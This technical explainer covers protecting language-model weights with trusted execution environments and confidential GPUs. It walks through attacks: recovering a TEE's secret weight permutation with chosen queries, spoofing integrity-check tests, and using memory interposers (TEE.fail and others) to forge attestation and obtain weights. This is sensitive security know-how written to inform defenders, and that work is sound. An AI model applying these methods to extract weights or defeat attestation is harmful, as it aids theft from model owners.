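But noise made this way always lies in the same ten dimensions, and the attacker can learn them by submitting an input of zeros for the TEE to hide. Suppose there is only one stored vector and the TEE returns (3, 3, 6). The attacker then knows that all the noise is a multiple of (1, 1, 2). Next, the attacker submits (1, 0, 0) and gets (5, 6, 10). Subtracting five times (1, 1, 2) leaves (0, 1, 0), which shows that the secret reordering moves the first entry to second place. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole order.

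In a simulation of the protocol, recovering the order for one layer of Llama-3-8B took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a model with 405 billion weights took 101 minutes. The attack needed at least ten samples of noise, and with that many it always worked. Storing more noise vectors only made the attack take longer.

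The copy is exact and runs at full speed without the TEE. It scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens per second instead of 18. Unlike the direction-matching attacks, this attack doesn't need a public checkpoint, so training the model from scratch wouldn't prevent it.

The attacker must feed chosen values to the TEE, which goes beyond the honest-but-curious behaviour that most of these schemes assume. Saini and colleagues added the stored noise to TransLinkGuard themselves, arguing that any version fast enough for a large language model would need it.

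SOTER already uses ten stored vectors to check the GPU's calculations, and TSQP uses the same method. The TEE mixes test inputs that have known answers with the real inputs, and each test is a random combination of the stored vectors. An attacker who compares two sets of recorded inputs can find the dimensions that the tests share, recognise every later test, answer it correctly and tamper with the results for all other inputs.

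### Masks that look random

Wang, Guan and colleagues similarly write in *SLIM* that schemes with security guarantees are slow because they call the TEE so often, and that the efficient ones are insecure. They propose another scheme meant to avoid both problems.

MOSAIC, the system whose designers questioned ArrowCloak's proof, takes another route. A notice on the news site of zkSecurity describes its masks as based on LWE and a related problem, and mentions models with 70 billion weights. One construction that fits this description adds a low-rank mask and small random errors to the weights, and keeps only remainders after division by some number q:

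$$W_{\text{exposed}} = W + AB + E \pmod q$$

If A and B are random and E is chosen suitably, the LWE assumption implies that AB + E looks like a random mask to anyone who doesn't know the secret. SVD no longer helps an attacker, because taking remainders destroys the pattern it relies on. The TEE can still subtract xAB with little computation, but it leaves xE in place, which makes the answers slightly inexact. The rank would have to be large enough for LWE to be hard, but it wouldn't have to grow with the width of the layer, so the TEE's share of the work would shrink in larger models.

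*Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing system, confirms that MOSAIC adds noise to its outputs and reports a test of its speed. The test ran MOSAIC on one trusted and three untrusted H200s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs) because the masked weights took up about 290 GB. The untrusted GPUs needed 479 milliseconds per generated token, or about two tokens per second. Maverick needed 22 milliseconds on a single untrusted GPU, but it offers different guarantees, and its times exclude preparing its masks.

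That setup also needs a GPU that the attacker can't inspect, so it suits a data centre better than a phone. An owner with such a GPU could instead run the whole model on it, if the model fits in its memory.

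## Confidential GPUs: keeping the whole model inside protected hardware

Nvidia builds a trusted execution environment into its recent server GPUs, starting with the H100 (Hopper generation) and including the B200 (Blackwell generation). It calls this feature confidential computing. The whole model runs inside the environment on its original weights, so a slower processor doesn't have to correct anything. With well-tuned software, confidential computing slows language models by a few percent.

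The protection works only if the owner can check that a server is genuine. In 2025 a team with less than $1,000 of equipment learned to forge the result of that check for Intel servers. Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise their products will stop such attacks.

### From encrypted file to running model

A company that wants to run its model on a rented server can upload the weights encrypted with an ordinary cipher and keep the key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the steps that follow. Much of Nvidia's system is proprietary, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out many further details from outside in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

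The server's CPU first starts a confidential virtual machine, which runs a complete operating system in memory that the CPU encrypts. The cloud company can stop this machine but shouldn't be able to read its memory. The CPU must support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, since the GPU can't provide the protection alone.

The GPU starts in a protected mode, where it runs only Nvidia-signed firmware. It also blocks the rest of the server from accessing its protected memory and most of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions of an H100 from outside, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value. Nvidia does not publish a full description of what those registers do.

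The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The next step is attestation, which relies on a private key burned into every GPU at the factory. This key certifies a second key, which signs a report of 64 measurements, mostly hashes of firmware and settings. A verifier traces the signature back to Nvidia, checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the hashes with Nvidia's list of approved values. The CPU signs a similar statement about the virtual machine.

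If both statements pass, the model owner releases the decryption key. The virtual machine can include a fresh public key in its statement, so the owner can encrypt the decryption key for that machine alone. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory the GPU can access. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into its own protected memory.

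### Where the weights are in the clear

| Place | Protection |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Bounce buffer and link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted with a key that the two share |
| GPU memory | Not encrypted; access controls and physical packaging |
| Links between GPUs, Hopper | Not encrypted |
| Links between GPUs, Blackwell | Encrypted |

Gu and colleagues explain that the weights can't stay encrypted in GPU memory, because the GPU needs plain numbers to calculate with. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write that they do stay encrypted there, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The memory chips share a package with the processor, and a thief who opened the package to attach probes would probably destroy it. Nvidia doesn't promise to stop such "sophisticated physical attacks".

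Some information also leaks from the traffic between CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves much of the information about the command queue readable. A hostile server could follow the progress of commands and perhaps repeat, drop or reorder some of them. The time certain transfers take also hints at their size. The researchers reported these findings to Nvidia, and none of them exposes the weights. The researchers couldn't fully check the path that ordinary GPU programs use because that software is closed-source.

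### Why moving data takes the time

The GPU doesn't need to decrypt anything in its own memory, so the calculation itself runs at full speed. While a model generates text, the CPU and GPU have to encrypt the data they exchange, but there is little of it, mainly commands and the chosen tokens.

Loading the model is the exception, because all the weights must cross the link. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB per second from CPU to GPU without protection and 3.5 with it, though other tests with protection in the same paper reached about 10. At these speeds, loading the 16 GB of Llama-3-8B takes 0.3 seconds without protection and 1.6 to 4.6 seconds with it. The encryption for each GPU runs on a single CPU core, so adding cores doesn't help.

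This has little effect on a service that loads a model once a day, but it slows down one that keeps swapping models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues switched between several language models on one H100. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, which means that protection reduced it by 31% to 41%.

Once the model is loaded, commands matter more than the volume of data. Asad and Grunseid found that protection adds about 12 microseconds to each command the CPU sends to a B200. Their software sent about 185 commands for each step of Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with nine billion weights:

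$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

With eight requests at once, protection raised the time per step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Throughput fell by a third, although encryption used almost no processor time.

The remedy is to record the whole sequence of commands so that the CPU can start it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent the commands separately and 1.04 times as long when it sent the recording. The first result works out at about 20 microseconds per command, so 12 microseconds is probably a minimum.

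Waiting for copies to finish can waste more time than the commands do. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. In protected mode, the standard version of SGLang, a popular serving program, had to finish the copy first, which left the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removed nearly all of that delay.

### Measured slowdowns

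Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models for Mozilla on a rented Google server. The H100 rows below come from their work and the B200 rows from Asad and Grunseid. Both teams compared the same kind of hardware with protection on and off.

| Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 100 | 14% |
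| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 | 17% |
| 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 | 34–39% |
| 1 B200, recorded commands, no overlapping copies | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 16 to 64 | 2–3% |
| 1 B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| 4 B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 32 | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 32 | About 3% |

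Wang and colleagues report somewhat larger percentages for the H100 because they divide by the protected speed. They also report that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token when requests arrived at a fixed rate. This increase is a poor guide to an ordinary service because most of the wait was probably queueing. Mistral-7B received ten requests per second, but in the other test the server never completed more than about 1.5 per second.

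The low B200 figures also need some caution, because Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in them, and their best results depend on changes that the standard software didn't yet include. Nvidia also reports "minimal performance overheads" on Blackwell. The Mozilla team didn't measure which steps took the extra time, so its larger losses may come from the H100, the software or both.

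With several GPUs, the links between them become the main source of slowdown. GPUs that share the work of each layer have to exchange results at every layer, and encrypting this traffic cut the bandwidth between B200s by 11% to 18%. They exchange the most data while processing the prompt. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, protection therefore reduced throughput by 14% for 256-token answers, but by about 3% for 2,048-token answers. Training, during which the GPUs exchange data constantly, took 11% to 24% longer.

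### Listening to the memory

Encryption on the link between CPU and GPU uses a counter, so the same message looks different each time it is sent. Server CPUs encrypt their main memory without a counter. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the encryption depends only on the key, the data and the address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a location shows 7F whenever it holds a 0 and C2 whenever it holds a 1. Anyone who works this out can read every later value there without knowing the key.

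Three attacks published in 2025 exploited this with an interposer, a small circuit placed between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Main target | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, older DDR4 memory | The key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, DDR4 memory | Protected memory; on SGX, attackers could read and change it |
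| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, current DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

WireTap and TEE.fail only record what passes through the interposer. Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same place in memory. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attack gets around the fixes Intel and AMD made after an earlier one. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), which someone who owns the server can easily get.

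In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a stolen Intel key to get around GPU attestation without extracting any key from an Nvidia GPU. They forged the CPU's statement and presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Applications that relied on both checks accepted a machine with no protection. A model owner using the same checks would have sent the decryption key to that machine, and its operator could have copied the weights from ordinary memory.

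A key taken from one server can sign false statements for any other, so a thief doesn't need to get into the data centre where the model normally runs. They could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and use a false statement to request the weights from the owner. This works only if the owner accepts any machine with a valid statement.

### The manufacturers' reply

Intel (2025) responded to the first two attacks by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to protect fully against someone with physical access, and that it wouldn't issue a vulnerability notice. Some newer Xeon processors have an integrity mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's position didn't change after TEE.fail (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD plans no mitigations because it considers physical attacks out of scope (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through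 DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

This doesn't fit well with what Nvidia tells its customers. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and gave interposers on DDR memory as an example. Nvidia relies on the CPU for that part, but neither CPU maker promises it.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update couldn't change the memory encryption of current CPUs. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel gave this up on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. According to Graz University of Technology's talk announcement *Past the Perimeter* (May 2026), about $50 of hardware was still enough to bypass the encryption reliably.

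Owners can instead check where a machine is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had already pointed out that users implicitly trust the cloud provider, even though attestation doesn't identify the provider. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing location checks or lists of approved CPUs. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. A list of approved CPUs would stop a thief who uses a server at home, but not a cloud company that attacks a server on the list.

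### Whom the owner still has to trust

The owner has to trust that Nvidia and the CPU maker designed the chips correctly, keep their signing keys safe and approve only sound firmware. Outsiders can't fully check this while so much of the system is closed.

The software inside the virtual machine has to be trustworthy too. Attestation identifies it but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. A flaw in the approved program could let a customer run their own code inside the protected area.

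The third party is whoever has physical access to the server. Chuang and colleagues write, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud". Confidential GPUs therefore protect weights much better against hackers and remote administrators than against a cloud company determined to steal them. That is still useful, because opening a server in a guarded building is harder to do unnoticed than stealing weights over the network.

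In a 2024 post on secure infrastructure, OpenAI called for weights that stay encrypted until they reach an authorised GPU, and for GPUs that can prove their identity. In a 2025 guide, Pattern Labs and Anthropic explained how to design a service that protects both weights and prompts. Neither document reports that a leading model already runs this way.

The largest models may not yet fit in a single protected virtual machine. A Blackwell virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs, and a B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight hold about 1.46 TB. A model with two trillion weights needs 2 TB at one byte per weight. Spreading it over several servers is awkward because protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so the data must go through the CPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a next-generation rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that form a single protected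 domain.

Confidential GPUs do little to protect a model that runs on customers' own devices. Liu and colleagues note that mature support is largely confined to recent Nvidia server products. Even Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, lacks it despite having a Blackwell GPU, according to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. Customers would also have the physical access and time that the memory attacks require.
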